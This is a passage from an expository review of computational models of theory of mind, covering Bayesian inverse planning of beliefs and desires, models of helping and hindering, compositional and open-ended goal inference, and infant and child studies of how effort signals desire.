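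Since the researchers dropped the five irrational walks, we can't learn from the experiment how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense as a way of getting lunch. The results are also averages over 16 people, as in the first two maze experiments. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) reused the scenarios in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* to test a program in which a language model writes the model of the agent, and they report that the published data contain only those averages.

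### Working out what the agent saw

In the second experiment, the agent could see things that the participants could not. The map showed places for food carts to the north, west and east, but not which of the three carts was where. Participants knew that the agent liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that he would keep searching until he found the best cart that was open. The Colombian cart was always open, but each of the others could be open or closed. The six ways to place the carts and four combinations of open and closed made 24 possible worlds. Baker and colleagues showed 19 paths to 176 people online and asked them how likely each of the six arrangements was.

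On one path, the agent can see the north cart from the start. He walks until he can also see the west cart, then goes back and eats at the north one without looking east. The north cart can't be the Afghan one, because he would have gone straight to it if it was open and wouldn't have come back to it if it was closed. He stopped searching after seeing the west cart, so that must be the Afghan one, and closed. The north cart must then be the Burmese one, because if it was the Colombian one, he would have gone on to look for the Burmese. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the model.

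A longer path can be less informative. If the agent looks north, west and east and then returns to the west cart, three arrangements are possible. The west cart may be Burmese, with the Afghan cart closed in the east, or it may be Colombian, with the other two carts closed and in either order. People were less certain here than on the shorter path, as the model predicted.

Across all the paths, the full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings. The model used the same account of sight, belief and planning as in the first experiment, although the researchers fitted $\beta$ again (1.5, down from 2.5). The heuristic's correlation was only 0.61, even with 48 weights fitted to predict 114 average ratings. This result is stronger evidence than the belief ratings in the first experiment, because participants had to use the agent's reactions to learn about the world and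 weren't asked what he was thinking.

The instructions made the task easier by telling participants what the agent liked and how he would search. With that information, a careful person can solve many of the complete paths by elimination, as above, without weighing probabilities. The paths that stopped partway are a better test of graded judgement. If the agent has seen a cart and moved on, the cart is probably the Colombian one, but it could be a better one that is closed. People's ratings and the model's both reflected that uncertainty.

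### Too many possible worlds

A computer can list and check all twenty-four worlds, but $n$ yes-or-no facts give $2^n$ worlds, so ten facts give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Baker and colleagues note that approximate planning programs can handle POMDPs with millions of states. Millions of states can represent only a little over twenty such facts, and describing an ordinary kitchen takes more than that.

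The observer's problem grows even faster, because the observer has to consider different beliefs about those worlds. Even if the observer ignores degrees of belief and asks only which worlds the agent has ruled out, there are $2^{2^n} - 1$ possible answers for $n$ facts, since the agent must leave at least one world open. Three facts give 255 possible answers, and five give more than four billion.

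*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which presents a neural network that learns to predict agents' behavior, also calls it intractable to predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world. It suggests learning a compact summary of those beliefs that a program could query.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer could start by treating all beliefs as equally likely, infer the student's desires from his whole path, and then use those desires to work out what he believed at the start. This observer wouldn't have to consider every combination of belief and desire at once, which Baker and colleagues don't claim people do, but would still need the list of possible worlds.

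Some beliefs would be hard to model even with unlimited computing power. Baker and colleagues imagine a man who finds the morning star less beautiful than the evening star. Both are the planet Venus, so a list of possible states of the sky would include none in which one is less beautiful than the other. They say it is an open question whether their approach can be extended to such beliefs.

People seem to avoid most of this work. If Sally sips from a coffee cup containing old wine and spits it out, we conclude that she didn't know about the wine. As Jara-Ettinger points out, we don't consider whether she knows that she is standing up or what she thinks the speed of sound is. The models he reviewed could judge only complete descriptions of an agent's beliefs. He suggests that an observer should begin by assuming that the agent sees the situation as the observer does, then consider only the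 differences that matter.

Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations of beliefs. An observer who assumes that the agent is wrong about at most one fact has only 21 to check, or 211 if the agent may be wrong about two. In the food-truck case, an observer who knows about the Lebanese truck would first assume that the student knows too. The walk would then make no sense, so the observer would try changing one belief and find that the walk is reasonable if the student expected the Mexican truck.

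This shortcut might also explain why people often project their own view of a situation onto the person they are talking to, a mistake shown in work by the psychologist Boaz Keysar that *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) cites. An observer who starts from their own beliefs and stops adjusting too early would make this mistake. But the shortcut doesn't specify how the observer picks which difference to try first, and Jara-Ettinger notes that the only way to find out whether a belief matters is to test it. He suggested the shortcut in a review article, and no experiment supports it.

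### Beliefs put into sentences

Everyday statements about beliefs are also partial. "She thinks the shop is open", for example, describes only one of her beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inverse planning could predict how people judge sentences like this.

In one experiment, 100 people watched animations of a player in a maze who wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, each door needs a key of its own colour, and some of the keys are in closed boxes. The player knows what is in each box, but the participants don't. At several points, the participants rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1", including some with "not", "and" or "or". For instance, if the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, he probably doesn't believe there is a blue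 key in it.

The program first uses a language model to translate the sentence into a logical formula. It then lists every combination of goal and box contents and uses the planner to work out how well each one explains the player's moves, which gives each combination $i$ a weight $w_i$. The probability of the sentence is the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations in which the player holds the belief:

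$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \,[\text{the player holds the belief in } i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The bracket is 1 if the player holds the belief in that combination and 0 if not.

The program's answers correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings of the belief sentences. A heuristic that assumed the player always moves physically closer to his gem reached only 0.04. It ignores keys, so it can't account for him walking away from the gem to fetch one. A rule of thumb about movement was no use for inferring beliefs here, unlike in the food-truck study.

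The 0.92 depends on an unusual prior. Suppose each of two boxes is equally likely to hold a red key or nothing. "There is a red key in box 1" is true in half of the possible worlds, and "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in three-quarters. An observer who treats all worlds as equally likely should be more willing to say that the player believes the "or" statement, even before he moves. The participants didn't seem to do this. The program matched them better when it gave every statement a starting probability of 50% than when it gave every world the same probability (0.92 against 0.86). Ying and colleagues suggest that people are willing to say someone believes something only if they have evidence for that particular belief. They accept that this isn't orthodox Bayesian reasoning.

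This work shows how a model can answer a question about one part of a belief, but the program still lists every possible world first. Ying and colleagues propose using a sample of worlds when there are too many to list. Since the player always knows what is in the boxes, he never has a false belief about them. Participants were in effect using his behaviour to infer what was in the boxes, much as Baker and colleagues' participants used the agent's path to infer where the food carts were. The study therefore can't show whether the method works for a sentence such as "he thinks the Mexican truck is behind the building" when the truck isn't there.

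### Where beliefs come from

The food-truck model can infer that the student expected the Mexican truck, but it can't represent the reason, such as his having seen it there the day before. Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in *Integrating Experience into Bayesian Theory of Mind*, propose that observers also infer a person's past experiences. Their model infers desires, knowledge and experience together, and it fitted people's judgements in two experiments. Experience could make the list of possible beliefs more manageable, because a single fact about someone's past, such as having worked in a building for years, makes many beliefs likely at once.

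Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, argue more broadly that Bayesian models generally take an agent's beliefs as given, when the real problem is to work them out from what the agent has seen and heard. In their main example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside, so with only the label to go on, she will think the bag contains chocolate. But if a friend she trusts has already told her it contains popcorn and to ignore the label, she will believe the friend. To work out what Sam believes, an observer has to know who told her what, in what order, and how far she trusts them.

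The complaint is only partly fair to the food-truck model. Gurney and Marsella base their complaint on papers that Baker and colleagues published in 2009 and 2011, and the 2017 model does derive the student's later beliefs from what he sees. But it doesn't derive his starting belief, $B_0$, from any earlier experience. It also can't represent a friend's advice or the student's trust in that friend, because the student learns only by seeing things for himself.

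Gurney and Marsella's alternative is a small network containing only the people, objects and sources that matter in a particular situation. A link from Sam to "the bag contains chocolate" represents Sam's belief, which is false if the bag contains something else. If Sam has never come across the bag, there is no link. A POMDP can't leave a belief out in this way, so even a student who had never heard of the Mexican truck would have to assign a probability to its being behind the building.

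Their observer doesn't keep a probability for every explanation either. It tries explanations one at a time, gives each a score $f_j$ between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the person's behaviour, and stops when its overall confidence is high enough. One formula they use for confidence after $\ell$ attempts is

$$C_\ell = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\ell} (1 - f_j)$$

Three explanations that each score 0.5 give a confidence of 0.875. But if the three fitted equally well, a Bayesian observer with equal priors would give each a probability of only a third. Gurney and Marsella say that the 0.875 measures confidence that the behaviour can be explained, not confidence in the chosen explanation. If every explanation fails, the observer trusts the links behind the failure less next time.

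These ideas lead to testable predictions. Changing the order in which Sam hears things, or who tells her, should change what observers think she believes whenever the theory predicts different networks. Having to reject an explanation should also affect how an observer later interprets the same person. Gurney and Marsella collected no data from people, but their simulation, using settings they chose themselves, showed that the parts of their theory can work together in a program.

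## Helping, hindering and desires made of several parts

In the food-truck model, the student's desires are a list of numbers, one for each truck. The desires of a father queuing to buy his daughter an ice cream don't fit such a list. He wants her to have what she wants, so if she decides she would rather go on the swings, he leaves the queue. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) modelled desires of this kind by making one agent's reward depend on another's.

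Their animations show two agents, Small and Large, in a maze that contains a flower and a tree. Small wants to reach one of the two. Large may want the flower or the tree for itself, or may want to help or hinder Small. If Large has one of these social goals, its reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_{\text{Large}}(s,a) = \rho\; \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[R_{\text{Small}}(s,a')\big] - c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of Large's action, and the expectation is over the actions $a'$ that Small might take. The weight $\rho$ sets how much Large cares about Small's reward compared with its own effort. Large is a helper if $\rho$ is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. The formula doesn't specify actions such as pushing or blocking, so Large can help by pushing Small towards the flower, clearing a boulder out of the way or stepping aside, depending on the maze.

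### One planner inside another

To work out the expectation, Large has to predict what Small will do, so Large's planner contains a copy of Small's. The observer doesn't know either agent's goal, so it has to run this double planner for every combination of their possible goals. The nesting could go on forever, with Small predicting Large's predictions of Small. Ullman and colleagues stopped it by having Small treat Large's moves as roughly random. They also assumed that Large knows Small's goal, which a real helper often has to guess.

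Suppose Small takes one step towards the flower, which makes the flower 88% likely to be its goal, and Large then pushes Small another step the same way. The push helps Small if it wants the flower and hinders Small if it wants the tree. Assume that Large pushes in the direction that suits its purpose 88% of the time, and that helping and hindering were equally likely beforehand. The probability that Large is helping is then 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. If Small had not moved first, the probability would have stayed at 50% after the push.

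Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, half of them with a boulder that only Large could move. Each video stopped at three points before the end, which made 96 clips. After each clip, participants chose Large's goal from the four possibilities and rated their confidence. Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a model that combined ten motion cues, such as the distance between the agents, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table shows how each model's predictions correlated with the average judgements.

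| Judgement | Inverse planning | Motion cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping against hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The cue model did slightly better than inverse planning when Large wanted an object and separated social goals from object goals equally well (0.84 for both), but it was poor at telling a helper from a hinderer. It also transferred poorly, with a correlation of 0.42 on the boulder scenarios when its weights were fitted only to the scenarios without a boulder. Ullman and colleagues give no matching figure for inverse planning, and they chose some of its parameter ranges because these fitted the animations well, so the comparison is less reliable than it looks.

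In one scenario, Large pushes Small one step towards the flower and then goes off to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because Small was almost there and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also mention that people often help someone who will probably fail anyway, whereas the model's helper acts only if Small has some chance of a worthwhile reward.

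A study published the year before gives better evidence against motion cues. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008), Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum asked 20 people whether each of two agents was approaching or avoiding the other. In the planning model, an approaching agent gets more reward the closer it is to the other agent, and an avoiding agent gets more the farther away it is. In some of the 56 animations, the agents moved in exactly the same way and only the gaps in the walls differed. If Red moved towards Green despite having an exit behind it, people said that Red was approaching. Without that exit, people were unsure, since Red might have been trying to get past Green and escape. The planning model predicted these changes, while the cue model's predictions stayed the same wherever the gaps were.

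The 2008 study didn't settle whether observers need the nesting, because two versions of the planner both accounted for people's answers. The first treated the other agent as moving at random, and the second predicted its moves from its goal. Helping someone requires knowing what they want, while approaching them doesn't, but Ullman and colleagues tested no model between the full nested planner and the motion cues.

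A better bottom-up model has since narrowed the gap. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* (2023) introduced SocialGNN, a neural network that represents each video frame as a graph of the agents and objects, with links for physical contact. It predicted people's judgements of social interactions better than an inverse-planning model did, which shows that not all bottom-up models are as weak as the ten hand-picked cues used in 2009. But SocialGNN had learned from people's judgements of 300 videos before each test on 100 others of the same kind, so it might not cope with a new kind of obstacle. People may use both methods. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* found that SocialGNN and an inverse-planning model each helped to explain activity in brain regions for social perception and in regions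 for reasoning about minds.

Ullman and colleagues also cited a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, in which infants preferred a character who had helped another up a hill to one who had pushed it down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed 567 infants, some of whom saw characters push an inanimate object up or down instead. Among those who saw a climber helped or hindered, 49% preferred the helper, which is no different from chance. Infants might recognise helping without preferring helpers, but the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that they recognise it. The results from adults don't depend on this experiment.

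### Coffee after food, coffee with milk, coffee or tea

Small's own desire is still to reach a single place. Suppose a modeller wants to describe what a woman would like in a café, but can assign only one number to each thing she might get.

If she wants coffee only after food, a reward of 10 for coffee is wrong, because she would get that reward whether or not she had eaten. If she wants coffee with milk but neither on its own, each has to be worth 0, which makes the pair worth 0 too. If either tea or coffee will do, giving each a reward of 10 makes both together worth 20, so the model predicts that she will get a coffee after finishing her tea.

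The modeller can get round this by making the state record what the agent has already had. For ten items, that multiplies the number of states by 1,024, or by nearly ten million if the order matters. The modeller must still know in advance which parts of the past are relevant. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks and environments, no reward function that ignores history can express the task.

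Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, built complicated desires out of simple ones with three connectives: And, Or and Then. "Coffee and milk, or tea, and then a scone" is one such desire. It can produce three intentions, meaning ordered lists of things to get: tea then scone, coffee then milk then scone, or milk then coffee then scone. The agent tends to choose the intention with the highest reward minus cost, and an MDP planner turns it into movements. Because the observer doesn't know which intention the agent chose, the probability of the actions is a sum:

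$$P(\text{actions} \mid \text{desire}) = \sum_{\text{intentions}} P(\text{actions} \mid \text{intention})\, P(\text{intention} \mid \text{desire})$$

As with subgoals, the prior favours simpler explanations, here desires with short descriptions.

Suppose an agent visits A and then C, when the opposite order would have been just as short. An agent that wanted "A and C" would choose this order half the time, while one that wanted "A then C" would choose it every time. If the two desires were equally likely at first, "A then C" has a probability of 67% after one such day and 80% after two. "A or B, then C" also fits, but it has a lower prior because it is longer.

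Thirty-three people looked at 19 pictures of an agent's walks over one or two days and rated three possible desires for each. In the case above they preferred "A then C", and they preferred it more strongly after seeing two identical days. The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a simpler model that had the same prior but checked only whether a walk satisfied a desire. People therefore seem to consider what else the agent could have done to get what it wanted.

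The experiment always offered people the three desires the model ranked highest, so it can't show whether they would have thought of those desires unprompted, or of others the model can't express. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues expect that observers also use connectives such as If and Not. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) takes the idea further with a robot system that infers whole programs, including subgoals and ordering rules, from a few demonstrations.

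Combining desires with And, Or and Then still doesn't show when a person wants one thing as a means to another. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A reward function can record that she values being vaccinated and that she values not having flu, but not that she values the first for the sake of the second. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its own reward plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things she values. If flu is worth −100 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, vaccination is worth 6 to her. An observer could then predict that she will lose interest if she learns that the vaccine doesn't work. The argument is philosophical, and he reports no experiment.

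### Goals that nobody has listed

A grammar can generate endless desires, so someone has to choose which ones to consider. Experimenters usually make this choice for the participants, as in the maze studies. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), for example, 60 people watched an agent begin to move some blocks and chose between two possible final arrangements.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list of possible goals in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. In their game, Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word while observers type their guesses. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, which leaves between 145 and 807 possibilities.

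The model gets its candidates from the letters already stacked, much as a phone completes a word. If the agent puts I on top of N and K, "pink" is an obvious guess. The model then runs the planner to check each candidate $g$ and gives it a weight:

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\, P(\text{moves} \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

$Q(g)$ is the probability that the completion step would propose $g$. Dividing by it keeps a word from gaining weight merely because the completion step is likely to propose it. If the agent next puts T on top of the P, it buries a letter it needs for "pink", so the planner gives that move a low probability and the model drops the guess. At every step the model proposes new words, reweights the old ones and keeps only a few.

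A hundred people each played eight of 16 rounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored the overlap between the models' guesses and people's, with 1 for identical guesses and 0 for no words in common. Their model scored 0.35, against 0.31 for a program that checked every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for word completion without planning. Guesses from two random halves of the participants overlapped at 0.44, so the model doesn't capture everything that people's guesses have in common. Its lead is small, and the researchers tuned the settings on the same human guesses they used for scoring.

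The specially designed rounds are more persuasive. When the obvious completions did not explain the agent's moves, people were considerably more accurate than word completion alone, which suggests that they were checking their guesses against a plan. When early moves were misleading, people stuck with the wrong word, and so did the model, but an exhaustive search would not have. The best-fitting model kept only two candidates at a time. A similar method could help robots. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that keeps an open-ended set of guesses about a person's goal and asks a question when the answer is worth the interruption.

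### Sharing a hot dog

The possible actions can be as open-ended as the possible goals. In September 2026, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, reported six experiments with 1,554 people who read short stories instead of watching shapes. In one story, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game with enough cash for one hot dog. They either go without, cut it in half with a knife, or take turns biting it. A language model suggested what else the pair could have done, usually two to four alternatives, and scored every option. The utility of an action was

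$$U(a) = w_v\, d\, g(a) - w_e\, \text{effort}(a) - w_d\, \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here $d$ is how much the pair want the hot dog, and $g(a)$ is how fully the action gets it for them. The last term is discomfort, which depends on how far the action exposes them to each other and shrinks as their intimacy $I$ rises from 0 to 1. The $w$s are weights, and $\gamma$ sets how the discomfort shrinks with intimacy.

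When participants knew two people's relationship, they took biting the same hot dog as stronger evidence of hunger if the pair were formal with each other than if they were close. When participants knew how hungry the pair were, they took sharing the hot dog this way as a sign of closeness, but a weaker one if both were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. The last two experiments replaced food with things like lip balm, sleeping bags and salary details, and the results followed the same pattern. Across the three pairs of experiments, the model's predictions correlated with changes in participants' opinions at 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988.

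These correlations describe averages over 16 stories and many participants, which hide most of the variation in individual answers. Chen and colleagues had planned to judge the models mainly by how well they predicted individual answers, and by that measure the evidence for the discomfort term is mixed. In two of the three experiments where people inferred desire, their planned model did no better than one without discomfort. It did better only after the researchers examined its errors and added a rule that gave some alternatives more weight. Their main reply is that people's inferences about desire clearly changed with the relationship, while the predictions of the model without discomfort barely changed.

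Unlike Ullman and colleagues, they treat the pair as a single planner with one shared desire. This avoids the nesting, but it can't represent Josh sharing only because Carissa insisted.

### Have people's goal priors been measured?

Researchers have mostly assumed people's priors over goals and desires. Ullman and colleagues gave all goals the same prior, as did Baker and colleagues in 2008, who also told participants that every combination of goals was equally likely. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave longer desires lower priors, a rule they borrowed from research on how people learn concepts. Chen and colleagues asked participants for ratings before revealing what the pair did, but gave the model uniform priors and compared only the changes in opinion.

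Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based their prior on the measured frequencies of English words, but these fitted people's guesses poorly until the researchers flattened them to make rare words more likely. They suggest building the prior from people's guesses instead.

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) comes closer to a measurement. In this study, people invented single-player games with scores, and the researchers translated the games into programs and trained a model to generate similar ones. The results tell us something about the goals people set themselves when they play, but an observer's prior is about the goals other people are likely to have. The word frequencies in Block Words suggest that what people expect can differ from what is common.

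## Infants and children who judge desire by effort

Infants can't read instructions or give ratings as the adults in these experiments did, but researchers can time how long they watch a scene. By ten months, infants seem to judge how much someone wants something by how hard that person will work to get it.

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposed that this is a basic part of how people understand each other. In their account, even young children assume that others choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward once they have paid its cost. If $R$ is the reward of an outcome and $C$ is the cost of the actions that lead to it, the utility of a plan is

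$$U = R - C$$

An agent picks the plan with the highest utility, and does nothing if every plan's utility is negative. Earlier models also subtracted a cost for each step, but the modeller usually fixed that cost in advance. In this model, the observer may have to infer the cost, the reward or both.

Suppose a woman will walk three minutes for a coffee but not five. If each minute of walking lowers her utility by 1, the coffee must add between 3 and 5. The walk she accepted sets the lower limit and the walk she refused sets the upper one. If she walks for an hour, she must want the coffee very much, and if she refuses to walk even one minute, she hardly wants it at all. Agreeing to a one-minute walk or refusing an hour-long one is less informative, because either choice fits almost any liking for coffee.

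Because people misjudge their own costs and rewards, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the softmax rule here too, so these limits are no longer strict. If doing nothing is worth 0, the coffee is worth 4 and $\beta = 1$, she makes the three-minute walk 73% of the time and the five-minute walk 27% of the time.

### Barriers, ramps and gaps

Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In a typical experiment, researchers repeat one scene until it is familiar, show two new scenes, and time how long the infant watches each before looking away.

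In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues used looking times to study whether infants expect efficient action. Infants watched one character hop over a barrier to reach another character. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the character still hopped than if it went straight across, although they had already seen it hop. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-olds also expect agents to minimize their effort.

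In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (Woodward, 1998), infants watched someone reach repeatedly for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places. The infants looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other object than when the person reached to the new place for the same object. They seemed to have learned which object the person was after, not just where the hand went.

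These studies suggested that infants know something about goals and the effort actions take. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants combine the two. In their first experiment, infants watched six short animations of an agent and two other characters, a square and a triangle. In each animation, the square or the triangle called to the agent, and a barrier fell in the agent's way. The agent jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a tall one.

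If the barriers take 1, 3 and 5 units of effort to jump, the square is worth between 1 and 3 units to the agent and the triangle between 3 and 5. The triangle must be worth more, but you couldn't tell this from the number of visits alone, because the agent reached both characters equally often. After seeing one jump and one refusal for each character, an observer who uses the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ and starts with every reward equally likely would be about 78% sure that the triangle is worth more. With $\beta = 2$, the observer would be 91% sure.

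The infants then saw the agent on level ground, halfway between the two characters. In some scenes it went to the triangle and in others to the square. The second and third experiments followed the same plan but replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps.

| What made the goal costly | Infants | Average looking time, agent chose the square | Average looking time, agent chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
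| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the agent chose the square, as they would if they expected it to prefer the triangle. Liu and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the difference in the first experiment, so they used a two-sided test (p = 0.019). They did predict it in the other two and used one-sided tests (p = 0.015 and p = 0.018), but both results would also be significant with a two-sided test. The experiments are small and the effects modest, but the second and third experiments replicated the first.

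Changing the scenery removed simpler cues. A taller barrier requires a longer, higher and faster jump, so infants in the first experiment might have been tracking distance or speed. The ramps kept distance and speed the same, but the agent still had to climb higher for the triangle. The jumps over the gaps all had the same height and duration.

The effort in all these cases is physical, and Liu and colleagues left open whether infants weigh risk or mental effort in the same way. *Dangerous Ground* later reported that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

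### Could something simpler explain it?

Visual novelty probably does not explain the 2017 results. Both test scenes took place on level ground that the infants had not seen the agent cross, and the agent had visited both characters equally often.

No single feature of the movement accounts for all three experiments, but infants could have used several cues, such as height in one experiment and width in another. Liu and colleagues addressed this by comparing their model with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards or particular cues. Only the full model accounted for all their results and for earlier findings on efficiency and preference. This favours the full model over those alternatives, but it can't rule out models that nobody has built yet.

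The infants may also not have needed the whole calculation. The agent crossed the medium obstacle for the triangle but refused to cross it for the square. An infant who compared only those two scenes would expect the agent to prefer the triangle, without working out a range for either reward. Liu and colleagues claim only that infants rank the rewards, and this comparison would be enough for that. The experiments don't show that infants have any sense of how much more the agent wants the triangle.

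Some critics object more generally that researchers read too much into such results. *What do infants understand of others’ action?* (2014) argues that what psychologists call action understanding is a mixture of different mechanisms for association and prediction. Other critics distrust looking times altogether, because the samples are small and infants also look longer at anything visually new.

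Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues tested the second complaint in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (2024), using 76 studies of 1,899 infants, including the three 2017 experiments. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at a scene that was visually new but made sense than at the scene they had grown used to, and a further 2.1 seconds longer at one that defied expectation. The second difference was in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies.

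Infants who more quickly lost interest in the repeated scene reacted more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to unexpected events. If surprise at an inefficient jump were just a reaction to a new sight, these infants should also have been more surprised by such a jump.

One test for publication bias suggested that small studies with weak results were missing, while another found no sign of this. Correcting for possible bias lowered the average effect of unexpected events from 0.29 standard deviations to between 0.17 and 0.23. The analysis is good evidence that infants have expectations about agents and objects, but it doesn't show that those expectations come from subtracting costs from rewards.

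### Choices that infants did not predict

If infants have a general model of costs and rewards, they should also be able to use it to predict choices they have never seen. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, an agent that likes bananas should take three rather than one, and should take whichever of two equally good bananas is easier to get. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, which reports three experiments, each with 24 ten-month-olds. The team included Csibra, who had worked on the original studies of efficient action.

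In the first experiment, an agent always approached the same kind of fruit, for example a banana rather than a strawberry. It then chose between one banana and three. Infants looked longer when it took the three (19.3 seconds against 15.0), the opposite of what the theory predicts. A Bayesian analysis strongly supported a difference, though a conventional test fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). The infants may have looked longer because the group of three was new to them. Another possible explanation is that they don't assume others want more of a good thing, even though infants of this age crawl towards the larger of two amounts of crackers themselves.

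The other two experiments put one banana behind a high wall and an identical one behind a low wall. Neither found a significant difference in how long infants looked. In the first, they looked longer when the agent jumped the high wall, as predicted (29.9 seconds against 27.1). In the second, which repeated the first without sound effects, they looked longer when the agent jumped the low wall (25.5 seconds against 21.0).

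Schlingloff and colleagues point out that infants could have explained the high jump by assuming that the banana behind the high wall was better. The theory allows this, because the infants had already seen the agent jump each wall for a banana. If the high wall takes 5 units of effort and the low wall takes 1, the banana behind the high wall must be worth more than 5 units, while the other need only be worth more than 1. Someone who thought the bananas might differ couldn't be sure which the agent would choose. But this defence makes the theory harder to test, because an observer can explain almost any effortful choice by imagining a large enough reward.

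Schlingloff and colleagues also suggest that infants at this age may notice only what the agent is pursuing, without comparing it to the options the agent doesn't choose. That would be enough to pass Woodward's task, where infants need only remember which object the person reached for.

Older infants have done somewhat better. In *Better Together*, where an agent chose only how to reach a goal, 14-month-olds looked longer when it took the more effortful of two ways (10.3 seconds against 8.1). *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues, 2024) returned to choices between goals, testing 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months. An agent could go through either of two doors to reach one of two identical balls, one nearer than the other. The film froze just as the agent set off, and an eye-tracker recorded where the infants looked.

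When looking at the two balls, infants spent 61% of the time on the nearer one, clearly more than half. When there were no balls, they spent 54% of their time looking at the doors on the nearer one, which the researchers could not distinguish from an even split. But the most important test, a direct comparison of the two conditions, was inconclusive, so the infants may just have been looking at whatever was closer to the agent. None of these later studies repeated the 2017 procedure, so they limit how far its result extends but don't contradict it.

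### Crackers, cookies and a puppet who can't climb

Five-year-olds can answer questions, which makes the evidence easier to interpret. *Children’s understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015) reports four experiments with 96 children aged five and six. In one, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when they were closer. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, treating its choice at equal distance as the better guide to what it liked. A child who equated choosing with liking would have said that it liked both equally, because it had picked each treat once.

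In another experiment, children had to infer how hard climbing was for two puppets. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and the other liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. That puppet had passed up the food it liked better, while the other had no reason to climb even if it could.

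Two-year-olds seem to consider effort when they judge whether someone is nice. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which one puppet made a toy play music at the first try and another needed several attempts. Toddlers at first judged the more skilful puppet to be nicer. After both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers still preferred to play with the skilful one but judged the other nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

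### Six scenes and ten months of life

The infants in the 2017 study had never seen the agent, the square or the triangle before, and they formed an expectation after six short scenes. The five-year-olds drew their conclusion from two choices. The IRL systems that engineers build often get far more data.

If Liu and colleagues are right, six scenes can be enough because the infants already assumed that agents weigh reward against effort, and only had to learn which of two characters this agent liked better. A machine with the same assumption built in could learn this from the same six scenes. How infants acquire the assumption is harder to explain. Ten-month-olds have watched people act all their lives, but they can't yet jump over barriers or gaps themselves.

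Studies of younger infants haven't settled how much experience infants need of acting for themselves before they can understand other people's goals. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) found that three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, could learn that a person was reaching for a particular object or towards a particular place, depending on which pattern they had seen. They didn't infer either goal when the person's movements were passive.

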